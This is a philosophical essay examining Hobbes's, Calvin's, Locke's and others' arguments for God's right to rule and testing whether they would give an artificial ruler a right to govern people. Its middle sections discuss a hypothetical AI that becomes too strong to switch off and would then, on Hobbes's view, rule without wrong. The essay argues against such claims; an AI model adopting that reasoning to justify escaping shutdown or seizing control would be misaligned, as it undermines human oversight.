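Some readers doubt that Hobbes was sincere. Altini (2013) takes God's omnipotence in Hobbes to be "only a reassuring word" for the necessary, mechanical motion of bodies. But Hobbes insists that reigning means ruling by speech, and moving bodies issue no commands, so on this reading there would be no divine king. Whether the argument succeeds does not depend on what Hobbes privately believed, because God does not appear in steps 1 to 5.

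### Leibniz and Pufendorf

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that the argument destroyed the idea of a just God. In *Reflexions On Mr. Hobbes Work On 'freedom, Necessity And Chance'*, which discusses Hobbes's dispute with Bramhall, Leibniz takes Hobbes to mean that God's acts are just because nobody has the power to punish or constrain him. He also complains that Hobbes sometimes treats statements about God as mere compliments. If so, "God is just" would not describe how God behaves.

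Leibniz gave the fullest version of the objection in his "Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice" (c. 1703). He argues that Hobbes confuses what someone can do with what he ought to do, and in effect revives Thrasymachus's claim in Plato's *Republic* that justice is whatever suits the stronger. Leibniz asks us to imagine that the world belongs to an invisible being of enormous power and intelligence who is also thoroughly evil. People might have to flatter this being in the hope that it would hurt them less, but its strength would not make its acts just. Leibniz holds instead that justice is the same in God as in us, only more perfect, as arithmetic is the same for a schoolboy and a mathematician.

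This objection also applies to step 3 of Calvin's argument. If will alone makes things right, then praising God for his justice is as empty as praising the metal bar for its accuracy, whether the will belongs to a father or a tyrant. Calvin can avoid the objection by relying on God's just nature and dropping the claim that God's will makes things just. Hobbes has no similar way out, because he has said that power is sufficient.

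Samuel Pufendorf, the German jurist who wrote *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), concentrated on the subject's duty to obey. Someone much stronger than I am can make me do what he wants, but only while I fear him. To oblige me, in Pufendorf's view, he also needs a just reason to demand my submission, such as having done me some great service or having my consent to his rule. This is again the difference between the robber and the judge. Hobbes could reply that God, unlike a robber, never leaves, but a robber who stayed permanently would still lack a judge's authority.

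Pufendorf also attacked the first step. He recalled an old fable about a horse and a stag in the same meadow. Each was able to graze there, he said, but neither had a right to, because the ability of one placed no duty on the other. A right in the full sense is something that other people must respect. Hobbes's natural right to everything is only a liberty, which means that nobody does wrong by using it, and a liberty to rule is compatible with everyone else's liberty to resist. The farmer with his own well does no wrong by drawing water because he takes nobody else's, whereas a right to rule is a right over other people, who had the same liberty to begin with.

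Step 4 is also doubtful, because it assumes that fear is the only reason anyone could have for laying down a right over others. A grown man in a room of five-year-olds has nothing to fear from them, but he has good reason not to take their toys. Hobbes imagines the irresistible man using his power to defend others as well as himself, but the argument does not require this, and the man would have the same right if he defended only himself.

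### Two omnipotent beings

Hobbes replies in a note to readers who found the doctrine hard, asking them to imagine two omnipotent beings and consider which would have to obey the other. He thinks they will admit that neither would. If so, human beings must be subject to God because, unlike such a being, they are not omnipotent.

The thought experiment does show that it is odd to suppose one almighty being could be under another's orders, and weakness may well be a necessary condition of being a subject. But a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Only car owners get parking fines, though owning a car does not mean that someone owes a fine. One omnipotent being might even owe the other something. If it had made the other a solemn promise, Pufendorf could say that it had a duty to keep its word, although nobody could make it do so.

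Bramhall complained that it dishonoured God to base our obedience on our helplessness rather than on the gratitude we owe him for our existence. Hobbes answered that it is nobler for a king to hold his kingdom by his own power than as a gift from people who break his laws. That is a fair reply about honour, but it doesn't answer Pufendorf's objection, because a king may hold his throne nobly and still have no claim on my conscience.

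The most defensible version of Hobbes's position accepts this and claims less. On that version, "God has a right to rule" means only that he wrongs nobody by ruling, and "we must obey" means that resistance is hopeless and irrational. The argument is then more coherent, but it no longer gives God practical authority. It also does little to ease the worry about degradation. In Hobbes's account of worship, the weak honour the more powerful in hope of benefit, for fear of harm, or in thanks for past favours. Kolodny would recognise much of this as the behaviour of social inferiors.

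### An irresistible machine

Hobbes's argument applies to a machine more easily than any other, because he wrote it to cover "any man of power irresistible". The machine would only have to be strong enough that all human beings acting together could not resist it. It would not have to have made us, love us or be wiser than we are. No existing system is that strong, but nothing in the idea of a machine rules it out.

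Hobbes's remark about oaths is an even closer match. He says people swear by God because only God both knows whether they are lying and can punish them however powerful they are. If there were a man whose subjects could not hide their malice from him, and no human power could resist him, a plain promise would be enough. An artificial ruler that read everyone's messages and controlled the police would be in much the same position.

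If a natural right is only a liberty, it is not obvious why a machine should lack one. Hobbes gives this liberty to every human being who needs it to survive, and a machine has to keep running too. The objection that a machine cannot have natural rights is stronger if a natural right is a moral claim that others must respect, but then Hobbes has not shown that human beings or God have one either.

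The ease of the transfer should count against the argument. A machine that cured diseases and one that kept people as a farmer keeps pigs would have the same title to rule, provided that both were irresistible. Leibniz invented his evil master of the world to embarrass Hobbes, and an artificial ruler could in principle fit the description. Anyone who thinks that such a machine would have no right to rule has to reject one of the steps, and steps 1 and 4 are the best candidates. Hobbes might have accepted the result, since he did not think that God's right depended on kindness to Job. But he could offer the machine only the thin right, which leaves its subjects free to escape if they find a way.

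The argument also makes the right to rule depend on the current balance of power, so it looks more like a description of who is strongest than a right. God never had to acquire his omnipotence, but a machine would start out as somebody's property, could be shut down, and would gain its right to rule only once it became too strong to stop. Before then its builders would do no wrong in switching it off, and afterwards it would do no wrong in ruling them. Someone who wanted to rule would thus have an incentive to build such a machine first, and everybody else would have an incentive to prevent it. If a second machine of equal strength appeared, the first would have something to fear from it and so, by step 3, a reason to give up its claim to rule everyone.

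### What Calvin's argument would require of a machine

Calvin's argument is much harder to transfer to an artificial ruler, because most of its premises concern what God is and has done rather than how much power he has. For Calvin, believers belong to God because God has redeemed them from sin and set them apart. An artificial ruler might rescue people from famine or war, but it could not redeem them from sin. The comparison of God to a potter and people to his clay does not support a machine's rule either, since people would have made the machine.

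Calvin's doctrine of adoption could apply in part to a machine ruler. Engineers could build one that overlooked honest mistakes, and its subjects would live with less fear than under a strict one. But they would not feel like its children, just as taxpayers don't feel like the children of a tax office that forgives small errors. Calvin's believers are confident because they belong to a family and have an inheritance they cannot lose through a bad day's work. A machine's leniency would be a policy that a change to its programming could end overnight.

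Calvin's own reasoning prevents his premise about God's will from applying to a machine. He argued that God's will is the standard of righteousness because nothing comes before it. But the data a machine learned from, the people who trained it and the company that paid them all come before its aims, and we can ask whether each was good. Anyone who thinks the machine's aims are excellent would have to defend them by a standard other than its will, and its subjects could use that standard too.

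A machine could meet one of Calvin's premises very well, that its subjects are unfit to judge its reasons. A system far more capable than we are might make decisions nobody could follow, including some that looked cruel but turned out to be wise. Calvin could tell believers to stop asking for reasons because he was sure that God was perfectly just. Without that assurance, the same gap in understanding is a reason for more caution. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's explanation can still look up his record or ask a second surgeon, and she would be unwise to have the operation if he forbade her to do either.

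## Locke on a maker's right over what he has made

John Locke thought that God's right to rule us comes from having created us, which Hobbes had denied. A potter may do as he likes with his pots because he made them, and Locke held that human beings belong to God for the same reason. He used the idea mainly to limit what people may do to each other, since someone who belongs to God can't be another person's property.

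### The workmanship argument

The argument appears near the start of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), where Locke describes people living without a common government. They are free, he writes, but not free to harm one another, because a single master sent them all into the world on his business, and "they are his property, whose workmanship they are". In steps:

1. God made every human being.
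2. A maker owns what he has made.
3. So every human being is God's property.
4. Nobody may destroy another's property, or use it for his own ends, without the owner's permission.
5. God has given no human being permission to destroy or use another.
6. So no human being may destroy or use another.

Step 4 applies a rule of ordinary morality, which a hotel guest would also break by burning the chairs to keep warm. Step 5 needs evidence, and Locke finds it in human equality. People have similar faculties and share one nature, so nothing suggests that God made some of them for others to use, as Locke believed God made the "inferior ranks of creatures" for us.

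Locke's argument relies on the appeal to equality to distinguish people from cattle. God made both, so the first four steps protect a cow as much as a person, yet Locke accepted that people may eat cattle. God's ownership protects a creature only until God permits somebody to use it. The argument exempts people from such use because of their rank, so they could lose that protection if they ever met something of higher rank.

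The six steps don't show that God has a right to rule. Locke wrote elsewhere that God is king because he is the maker of us all, but owning something is different from having authority over it. A farmer who owns a horse may ride it or sell it, but the horse has no duty to obey him. Locke's argument therefore needs the further premise that whoever may decide what a rational creature is for may also bind it by his commands. This premise is natural enough if one thinks of human beings as servants with a master, but step 2 does not supply it.

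### Selling oneself and raising children

In a later chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that a man cannot enslave himself by contract, however willing he is and whatever he is paid, because "No body can give more power than he has himself". A man has no right to take his own life, so he cannot give anyone else the right to take it, just as a tenant cannot sell the house he rents.

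For Locke, people have no right to dispose of their own lives because they belong to God. The University of Utah's *John Locke*, an introduction to his views on suicide, notes that he adds a second reason, descended from Plato, that nobody should desert the post to which God has appointed him. Someone who owned himself outright could presumably sell himself, so God's ownership protects people from making that bargain. It also means that the citizens of a country could not give a ruler, whether a king or a machine, absolute power over their lives, even by a unanimous vote, because none of them has that power to give.

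Locke allowed one exception, for a man who has forfeited his life by doing something that deserves death. Whoever has him in his power may put off killing him and make him work instead. Locke says that a slave who finds this worse than death can resist his master and so bring about "the death he desires", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on suicide. The exception also left room for dispute about what Locke meant to justify, and *Locke’s “Of Slavery,” Despotical Power and Tyranny* reports that there is no consensus on whether he defends slavery. The historian David B. Davis called him the last major European political theorist to do so, whereas David Wootton, who edited Locke's political writings, thinks the only defensible conclusion from Locke's discussion is that owning slaves is illegitimate. Wootton knows that Locke actively helped make policy for slavery in the colonies, so on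 this reading Locke's conduct is a poor guide to what his premises imply.

Locke's second application is to children. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he writes that Adam and Eve, and all parents after them, had to feed and educate their children "not as their own workmanship", but as the workmanship of God, to whom they would answer for them. A parent is like someone looking after a neighbour's dog, who may decide when it eats and where it sleeps but will have to account for its condition when the neighbour comes home.

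### Why parents do not own their children

Locke spent a chapter of the *First Treatise* arguing against the idea that parents own their children. Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the authority of kings to Adam's fatherhood, had claimed something close to this. Step 2 also appears to imply it, since parents seem to make their children.

Locke first remarks that someone who gives a thing away does not always have the right to take it back. He then denies that a father gives life at all, since that would require making the parts of a living creature, fitting them together and putting a soul into them. Even anatomists, after careers spent on dissection, admit that they don't know what many of the parts are for, and a ploughman who fathers a son knows less. Locke argues that a father who had really made his child's body should be able to repair it when it fails, or at least say what is wrong with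 it. He adds that most fathers act on sexual desire and don't even intend to make a child. Those who do intend it contribute little more than Deucalion, who in the Greek fable made people by throwing stones over his head. And if begetting did confer absolute power, the mother would have at least an equal share of it.

In his introduction to a modern edition of the text, Anthony Comegna finds behind the mockery the theological point that a father cannot be the absolute master of his child's life and also respect God as the one supreme authority. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a father's ignorance should matter.

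Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who revived Locke's theory of property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that parents' ignorance of how a child is made could not matter to whether they own it. Locke held that people come to own things by working on them, so a man who clears and plants an unclaimed field owns the wheat. But the farmer doesn't know how wheat grows either. Requiring full understanding would leave hardly anyone owning anything, and dropping that requirement would mean that parents own their children. The philosopher Lawrence Becker added in 1976 that conceiving, bearing and nursing a child does not differ from gardening in any way that would help Locke.

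Nozick also ruled out two replies. Locke could not say that human beings are the kind of thing nobody can own, because he says that God owns them. He also could not say that God's prior claim to human beings excludes ours, because God has a prior claim to the wheat as well.

*Creation and Authority* (Franklin-Hall, 2012) argues that Locke is separating God from all other makers in this passage, and that Nozick was wrong to read him as separating two kinds of human making, one that confers ownership and one that doesn't. On Franklin-Hall's reading, God creates things from nothing and so settles their nature, which in turn settles how they ought to behave and how others ought to treat them. Other makers produce things by rearranging materials that already exist. The creator's will lays down the law of nature, and producers have only the rights that law gives them.

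Neither the farmer nor the father invented the nature of what he grows, so neither has a creator's unlimited right over it. The farmer still owns his wheat, because the law of nature allows people to live on the lower parts of creation, and it would be unfair for a neighbour to take the product of his work. But this rule governs how equals divide such goods among themselves, on the assumption that people are not among the goods to be divided. The father's work on his son therefore gives him no title to the son.

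This is a good answer to the first dilemma, and Locke's text also contains an answer to Nozick's objection to the second escape route. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke says that human property in animals is, with respect to God, only a "liberty to use them, which God has permitted". In Genesis, he notes, God let Adam rule the animals but not eat them, and only later gave Noah permission to eat them. Similarly, a landlord may let his tenants pick the apples but forbid them to cut down the trees. So God's prior ownership can exclude private ownership of children without excluding private ownership of wheat, provided there is some way to know what he has permitted.

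Locke's argument is weakest where he concedes, in passing, that anyone who really could frame a living creature and give it a soul "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim. No human being could ever have such a claim if creating means making from nothing, but somebody someday might if it means designing a creature's nature. Franklin-Hall asks in a footnote whether advances in biological engineering or artificial intelligence would give us the rights of a creator. Locke could reply that whatever we make belongs to God because we ourselves belong to God, but Franklin-Hall admits that this would make the discussion of anatomists and ploughmen unnecessary.

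### Why making should confer ownership at all

Locke thought step 2 hardly needed defending. In an early essay on the law of nature, which Franklin-Hall quotes, he asks who will deny that the clay is subject to the potter's will, and that the hand that formed a pot may shatter it.

A potter's right over his pot is easy to accept because no one else had a claim to the clay and nothing done to the pot is good or bad for it. But a human being has a life that can go well or badly for him. If the thing made has such a life, we can no longer settle how its maker may treat it by asking who else has a claim to the materials.

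Locke's first reply to Filmer's side is that giving someone a thing does not always entitle the giver to take it back. This is a problem for Locke too, because it means that God's having given us life does not show that he may end it. A man who gives his sister a kidney cannot ask for it back after a quarrel. Locke might say that God only lends us life, which fits his remark that God made us to last as long as he pleases. But a lender still owns what he lends, so this answer assumes what step 2 was supposed to prove, that God still owns us.

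God's right over us might instead rest on our continuing dependence on him. Locke insists that God goes on making living souls, and he repeats the biblical saying that in God we live and move and have our being. Everything we do would then use strength that God is supplying at that moment, which is a greater debt than anyone owes a parent. Still, a hospital that keeps a patient alive on a ventilator does not come to own her, even if it does so without interruption for eighty years.

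Franklin-Hall offers a more interesting defence. He takes "property" to be Locke's metaphor for a creator's right to determine what a creature is for and how others should treat it. God gave us the desire to preserve ourselves and the reason to govern ourselves, so we can discover what he wants us to do by studying our nature. This explains how creation could be connected with duty, which the example of the pot does not. But a creator can settle what is good for someone without having authority over him. Suppose a geneticist designed a child who needed ten hours' sleep a night. She would have determined something about how he ought to live, and it would be sensible of him to go to bed early, but she would have no right to make him do so as an adult.

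That leaves the possibility that God's right depends on his character as well as on his having made us. In the passage on workmanship, Locke describes the maker as omnipotent and infinitely wise. In the fourth book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke suggests that we could demonstrate morality as rigorously as mathematics if we started from two ideas. The first is the idea of a supreme being, infinite in power, goodness and wisdom, who made us and on whom we depend. The second is the idea of ourselves as rational creatures.

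God's wisdom might play a small part in the argument. We can infer what God wants from the way he made us only if he made us sensibly. A wise maker who gives a creature reason presumably means it to reason, whereas a careless one may have had no purpose in mind. On this view, God's wisdom helps us work out what his law is, but his right to make law still comes from having created us.

Locke's argument depends heavily on the maker's goodness. Suppose a powerful being made a race of people because he enjoyed hunting them. They are his workmanship, and their long legs and strong lungs show that he made them to be chased. If making them is enough to give him a right over them, he does them no wrong by hunting them, and they do wrong if they hide. Locke would surely have rejected this. He wrote that law directs a free agent to his proper interest, and that a law would vanish as useless if people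 would be happier without it. The hunter's law fails that test. A critic may then ask how much of God's authority comes from his having made us and how much from his being good. If an equally wise and good stranger came upon a human race that nobody had created, Locke would need to explain why the stranger's commands would be only advice.

### How much of Locke depends on God

Interpreters disagree about how central workmanship is to Locke's thought, and the answer affects what someone who doesn't believe in God could borrow from him.

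James Tully, in *A Discourse on Property* (1980), treats the maker's right as the model for nearly everything in Locke's theory. On his reading, God's relation to his creatures explains their duties and rights, and a person who makes something by his own intelligent effort stands towards it somewhat as God stands towards him. Human ownership is limited because people hold what they have in order to carry out their duties to God. This reading takes Locke's language seriously, but it treats God's making and human making as differing only in degree, and so it revives Nozick's problem about parents and children. A couple who planned a child carefully, with medical help, would have some of a maker's standing towards that child. Franklin-Hall instead bases Locke's theory of property on respect for equals, and rejects the idea that Locke deeply revered production as such.

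A. John Simmons (1992), in *The Lockean Theory of Rights*, finds secular arguments in Locke alongside the theological ones. He suggests thinking of labour as bringing outside objects into line with our own plans, instead of as a substance that we mix with them. Unlike a field, a child has or will have plans of her own, so her parents cannot simply fit her into theirs. Locke also says in the passage on workmanship that creatures with similar faculties should not treat one another "as if we were made for one another's uses", and someone can believe that without believing that anybody made us.

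Jeremy Waldron replied in *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002) that the equality in this second half is itself theological. Locke knew that people's minds are unequal, and even thought that some men differ more in understanding from other men than from some beasts. He based equality on the power to form general ideas, because anyone with that power can grasp that God exists and that they must follow his laws. A believer can see why this power matters so much, since it identifies those whom God has sent into the world with work to do. Without God, it is unclear why a modest ability to think abstractly should make a dairymaid the equal of Isaac Newton, or why creatures that lack it may be eaten.

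Waldron is right that Locke's own explanation for the line between humans and other animals is religious, but there may be others. Creatures who can understand a rule can make agreements, give reasons and take the blame when they break their word, and they plausibly owe each other a kind of respect that they don't owe to sheep. Children are harder to include. Locke counts them as equals in the making because he thinks it evident that God means them to grow up. Franklin-Hall leaves open whether an appeal to a child's potential can work without that belief.

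If Simmons is right, a secular reader can keep Locke's ban on using people but not God's right over them, which is the part that might have served as a precedent for rule by an AI. If Tully or Waldron is right, both the ban and the right depend on belief in a creator, and no one can transfer either to a ruler who created nothing.

### The ranks above us

Locke states his principle of equality before he mentions workmanship. He writes that nothing is more evident than that "creatures of the same species and rank", born to the same advantages and faculties, should be equal without subjection, unless God, their lord and master, sets one above another by a clear declaration of his will. Locke aimed this exception at kings who claimed God had appointed them. But the principle covers only creatures of the same rank, so it leaves open how creatures of different ranks should stand to one another.

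Locke had reason to care about this because he thought such creatures existed. In the third book of the *Essay* he observes that the visible world has no gaps. Some fish can fly, some birds live on the water, and plants shade into animals so gradually that it is hard to say where one kingdom ends. He infers that the scale probably continues upwards just as gradually, through kinds of spirits we cannot picture. He reasons that because we are much further from God's perfection than from the lowest thing that exists, there are probably far more kinds of creature above us than below. Later he adds that humans are in all probability among the lowest intellectual beings.

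One of these spirits, after reading the *Second Treatise*, might reason that human beings may use cattle because they have a mental power that cattle lack, so it may use human beings because it has mental powers that human beings lack. This parody is surprisingly faithful to Locke as Franklin-Hall summarizes him, since in that summary our greater perfection makes us nobler than the beasts and gives us dominion over them.

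One of Locke's two replies is that dominion always needs permission. He argues against Filmer that even Adam gained no right to rule from being created directly by God, because God had also created the lion directly, and before Adam. Our superiority to cattle does not by itself entitle us to eat them, but it is part of the evidence that God allows it, along with our need for food and the fact that we cannot live without using something. A spirit that needs no food has much weaker evidence that God meant us for its use.

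His other reply depends on the line that Waldron emphasised. When Locke asks in the *Essay* who is subject to the moral law, he says that a monkey that could use general signs and reason about general ideas would be, and that in this sense it would be a man. It would only need to be able to understand the law, and any greater intelligence would make no difference. If such a monkey would be our equal, a spirit should be too, since it lives under the same law and serves the same master. Even much greater ability does not entitle one servant to treat another as an object for his own use.

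The spirit could object that we have shown only that there is one line that matters. A dog has memory, which an oyster may lack, but the dog still ranks below us. There may be a second line as far above general ideas as those are above memory. Locke's best answer is that accountability is unlike other abilities, because a creature that can be blamed for disobeying has been given duties of its own and so cannot exist merely to serve somebody else's purposes. I think that sort of answer can survive without theology, but it addresses the claim that higher beings may *use* us, not the claim that they may govern us for our own good.

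In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke writes that age, virtue and outstanding ability may earn someone precedence but give him no authority over others. Locke makes this point only about human beings, but his reason for it easily extends to spirits, since an abler creature under the same law is still a fellow subject. He expected anyone who claimed to be more than that to show God's appointment or the other person's consent. On the most consistent reading, then, superior rank alone gave the spirits no right to rule, though Locke does not say so in the sentence about species and rank.

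### Human beings as the owners of the machine

Human beings would have made the artificial ruler, not the reverse. Steps 1 to 3 therefore seem to support the opposite conclusion, that human beings own the machine because they made it and that it has no right to rule them.

If a machine has no moral standing, its developers do own it, as a farmer owns his plough. The case is harder if the machine understands general ideas and can follow a moral law, as a competent ruler presumably would. Locke's example of a rational monkey suggests that such a machine would count as a "man" in the moral sense. He does specify a "corporeal" rational creature, but racks of processors are physical enough to qualify. The developers would then be in the position of the father, because they produced the machine from materials and human writings that already existed, and producing a moral equal does not confer ownership.

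Engineers would also fail Locke's test of the anatomists, because they train present systems on large amounts of data instead of designing each part, and often cannot say where a fault lies or how to mend it. Future engineers might do better, and could then invoke Locke's concession about a maker's claim to destroy his workmanship. But they would have to explain why that concession should outweigh his remark that givers cannot always take back their gifts.

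The reversed argument thus gives people less than they might want, but on Locke's principles they could still switch off a dangerous machine, whether or not they owned it. He requires us to preserve others only when our own preservation "comes not in competition", and he allows us to restrain an offender.

### A machine that produces people

Suppose a machine raises a thousand children from frozen embryos on a remote island with no human adults. It intended to produce every child, and it can list their organs, explain what each organ is for and repair most of these organs, so it passes the tests that Locke's ploughman failed. If Nozick's reading of Locke is right, the machine has a good claim to own the children.

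On Franklin-Hall's reading, a machine that raises children from human embryos has no maker's right over them, because the embryos already had a human nature that the machine did not invent. It is a producer like any other parent. It does have a guardian's authority. Locke says that a father has power over a child only because he cares for the child, and that a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has the same power. The machine may therefore set bedtimes and require the children to learn arithmetic. Its authority ends when they are old enough to know the law they live under. After that they owe it at most honour and gratitude, if one can owe these to a machine.

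A machine that designed a new kind of rational creature, and chose its desires and pleasures, would come closer to what Locke meant by a maker. It still would not have made anything from nothing, and people would have made the machine itself. But readers who think that the new creatures should be free at twenty-one are more likely to think so because nobody can own a person by having designed her than because of these differences. That judgment counts against step 2 in general, including its use for God. A believer can reply that God, unlike any machine, creates from nothing and is perfectly good, but will then have to explain why creating from nothing matters.

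At most, the argument would cover the creatures that the machine had made, not people born in the usual way, whom an artificial ruler would have to govern first.

### A machine of higher rank that made no one

In the remaining case, which is the closest to that of Locke's spirits, a machine has made nobody but surpasses us as far as we surpass cattle, and its claim to rule us rests on that superiority. No existing system has been shown to belong to a higher rank in Locke's sense, which would require a new kind of mental faculty, not just more speed or knowledge. If one did belong to a higher rank, it would still be our equal under the moral law by the reasoning Locke applied to the monkey, and its superiority would give it no jurisdiction over us.

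Defenders of rule by a superior AI might argue that its fitness to govern shows it was appointed to govern, but Locke's reasoning about parents does not support this. Locke did not require an explicit revelation. He thought that God's will was visible in nature, and that a mother's milk and both parents' affection show that God appointed them to look after their child. But he could infer God's purposes from the mother's nature because he believed that God had made her. A machine's abilities are evidence of what its engineers wanted, and a company can build a machine to govern without having any right to choose the government.

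Defenders of rule by a machine might point to everything it provides. Filmer's followers could say that Adam owned the whole earth, and that the owner of all the food may refuse it to anyone who will not obey him. Locke answers that a man who uses another's hunger to make him a vassal is like one who seizes a weaker man, holds a dagger to his throat and offers him death or slavery. He holds that people in extreme want have a right to a share of others' plenty. By this reasoning, a machine that had built and ran every farm and power station would not thereby gain authority over the people who depended on them. Those people could agree to be governed by it, but they could not agree to give it absolute power over their lives, because Locke holds that no one can consent to slavery.

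## Superior wisdom and goodness as a title to rule

Locke thought that outstanding ability might earn someone precedence but never authority. Plato and Aristotle were more willing to let someone superior rule if the superiority was great enough, and later defenders of God's right to rule added that his goodness makes obedience honourable. Of the arguments for divine rule, the one from superior wisdom and goodness looks most useful to a defender of an artificial ruler, because it depends on the ruler's qualities and not on whether the ruler made or redeemed us.

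### Herdsmen, gods and heroes

In Plato's last dialogue, *Laws*, an Athenian visitor tells a story about the age when the god Kronos ruled the world. Kronos knew that no human being can have unchecked control of human affairs without becoming proud and unjust, so he gave the cities rulers of a nobler race, spirits called daemons. The Athenian says people do the same with animals, since we don't put oxen in charge of oxen or goats in charge of goats. The daemons governed "with much comfort to themselves and much to us", and human beings lived in peace, order and justice.

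In Plato's story, the daemons are qualified to rule mainly because power doesn't corrupt them, as it does human rulers. The comparison with herding suggests that they deserved to rule because they were cleverer, but a clever man may be as easy to corrupt as a stupid one. Herdsmen are also a poor example of uncorrupted rulers, since they eat their goats. Thrasymachus makes a similar point in the *Republic* when he says that shepherds fatten their sheep to be eaten.

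Plato's Athenian concludes that people should obey the immortal element in themselves, which is reason, and call what it arranges law. He does not advise them to look for new daemons. He wants magistrates to be servants of the laws, and he would give the highest office to the citizen most obedient to them, not to the richest, strongest or best born.

In *Politics*, Aristotle says it would be better for the same group to rule permanently if its members surpassed other people in body and soul as much as gods and heroes were supposed to surpass men, and if this superiority were undisputed and obvious to those they ruled. Because such rulers are hard to find, he prefers that citizens take turns ruling.

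Earlier in the same work, Aristotle considers one man whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's. Such a man would be like a god among men, and laws made for equals would not fit him. Greek democracies dealt with citizens who became too powerful by ostracism, voting to banish them for some years, and Aristotle grants that this has some justice. But he thinks it would be wrong to banish a man for supreme virtue, and absurd to make him a subject, which would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that everyone should gladly obey such a man as king for life.

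This argument works by elimination, but it leaves out one possibility. The citizens could let the man live among them, ask his opinion on everything and then vote, which would neither banish him nor waste his ability. Aristotle also remarks that the best flute should go to the best player, whatever his birth or looks, because a fine instrument is wasted on anybody else. Political power could go to the ablest statesman for the same reason, but citizens, unlike flutes, have opinions about who governs them.

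### Abdiel's answer to Satan

*Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic of 1667, contains the fullest argument about whether such obedience is degrading. In the fifth book, God proclaims his Son king over the angels, and Satan urges them to refuse. Satan admits that angels differ in rank, and says that "Orders and Degrees" are compatible with liberty. But he argues that nobody may claim a monarchy over beings who are equally free, even if they are less powerful and less splendid than he is. He adds that the angels need no laws because they do no wrong without them.

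Only the seraph Abdiel objects. He says that God made the angels and may therefore give them laws, and that they know from experience how good God is and how much he cares for their dignity. He adds that the new king will raise their standing. Satan replies that nobody remembers being made, and that the angels' strength is their own.

In the sixth book of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan and Abdiel meet again on the battlefield, where Satan sneers at the loyal angels as lazy servants who have practised only feasting and singing. Abdiel answers that obedience is not servitude "When he who rules is worthiest, and excells Them whom he governs". He says that servitude is serving the unwise, or a rebel against his betters, as Satan's troops now do, and that Satan isn't free either, because he is a slave to himself.

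Abdiel makes servility depend on the quality of the master, which is plausible to a degree. An apprentice has no reason to be ashamed of following a great violin maker's instructions, but a man who takes orders from a fool may feel ashamed. Unlike the apprentice, however, the angels cannot leave without a war. Pettit would object that a slave with an excellent master is still a slave. Abdiel's reply therefore eases the worry about following bad orders more than the worry about being unable to refuse.

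Abdiel also relies on more than merit. He says that God or nature *ordains* the ruler, and in the earlier debate he begins with the fact that God made the angels. If merit alone gave a right to command, every angel would have authority over every slightly inferior one. Pruss (2007) notes that Thomas Aquinas accepted a version of this, holding that lower angels must obey higher ones and that human beings must obey even the lowest angel that had not fallen. Few people would accept that more intelligent humans have the same authority over less intelligent ones.

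### The argument and its weakest step

Without the appeal to creation, the argument for God's right runs as follows:

1. God knows everything, including what it is best for each person to do.
2. God is perfectly good, so he never commands anything except what it is best to do.
3. So everyone always has excellent reason to do what God commands.
4. If someone always has excellent reason to do what a being commands, that being may oblige him by commanding.
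5. So God may oblige everyone by commanding.

A believer could dispute the second step, because God might choose between several equally good actions. The fourth step is much weaker, because an adviser's infallibility gives you more reason to listen but doesn't turn its advice into an order. If a satnav never made a mistake, you would have an excellent reason to turn left whenever it told you to, but you would not wrong it by driving straight on.

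Mark Murphy's *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) separated the third step from the fifth. Murphy distinguishes the compliance thesis, that everyone has decisive reason to do what God says, from the authority thesis, that everyone is under God's authority. He accepts the first and argues that none of the usual arguments establishes the second. Hadsell's *Divine authority as divine parenthood* puts the difference in terms of explanation. If God has practical authority, his command must be at least part of what makes an action right, as the judge's order makes it right to hand over the car.

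Defenders of God's authority sometimes try to derive a duty to obey him from love or gratitude. They argue that everyone ought to love God and that whoever loves God ought to obey him, so everyone ought to obey him. Pruss uses the case of a surgeon to show that this form of argument is invalid. She ought to cut out a patient's tumour, and if she does, she ought to stitch the wound. But if she never operates, her failure to stitch him up is not a further fault. Similarly, someone who fails to love God may not be neglecting a further duty to obey him.

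Pruss thinks he can repair the argument by making obedience part of love instead of a result of it. To love someone, he says, is to treat that person's reasons as your own. If a friend has chosen to be a vegetarian, you have as much reason to cook him a meatless dish as if you had made the choice yourself. God's choices create such reasons too, and according to Pruss they outweigh ours because God has greater dignity and has already given our plans their due weight.

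The vegetarian friend gives you a reason to cook lentils for him, but not to give up meat yourself. Pruss needs something stronger in God's case, because God has views about how those who love him should live. Between human beings, love often doesn't require following such views. A wife isn't obliged to leave her job because her husband wants her to, however much she loves him. Pruss can reply that husband and wife are equals, so their dignity doesn't settle the matter. His argument then depends on the claim that one being's will can count for more than another's because of what that being is, which is close to what Satan denied.

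### Murphy's God and his volunteers

Murphy concludes that God has authority only over those who have submitted to it. Dodsworth (2011), in *Understanding Divine Authority*, compares this to joining the army, where a drill sergeant's orders don't bind a civilian until he enlists. Murphy also thinks that people have decisive reasons to submit to God in every part of their lives, so anyone who refuses is at least irrational and perhaps guilty.

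Murphy starts from the vagueness of ordinary moral principles. A man who knows that he ought not to drink to excess still has to decide what counts as excess, and he might let his wife decide. Once he has chosen to do so, he has a reason to stop drinking when she says so, because a reasonable decision stands until something new gives him reason to reconsider it. Submitting to God, which is not quite a promise, means letting him fill in the details of moral principles in the same way.

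Dodsworth doubts that this gives people a decisive reason to submit. Most people manage with vague principles and decide how much to help a friend when the friend needs it. The wife may stop her husband drinking whenever he looks tipsy, which is no more consistent than his own practice. God would be consistent, but his commandments are often vague. "Honour your father and mother", for example, does not settle whether someone should move back home. Dodsworth does think that a Christian who already loves God has a decisive reason to submit, though that will not persuade someone who doesn't.

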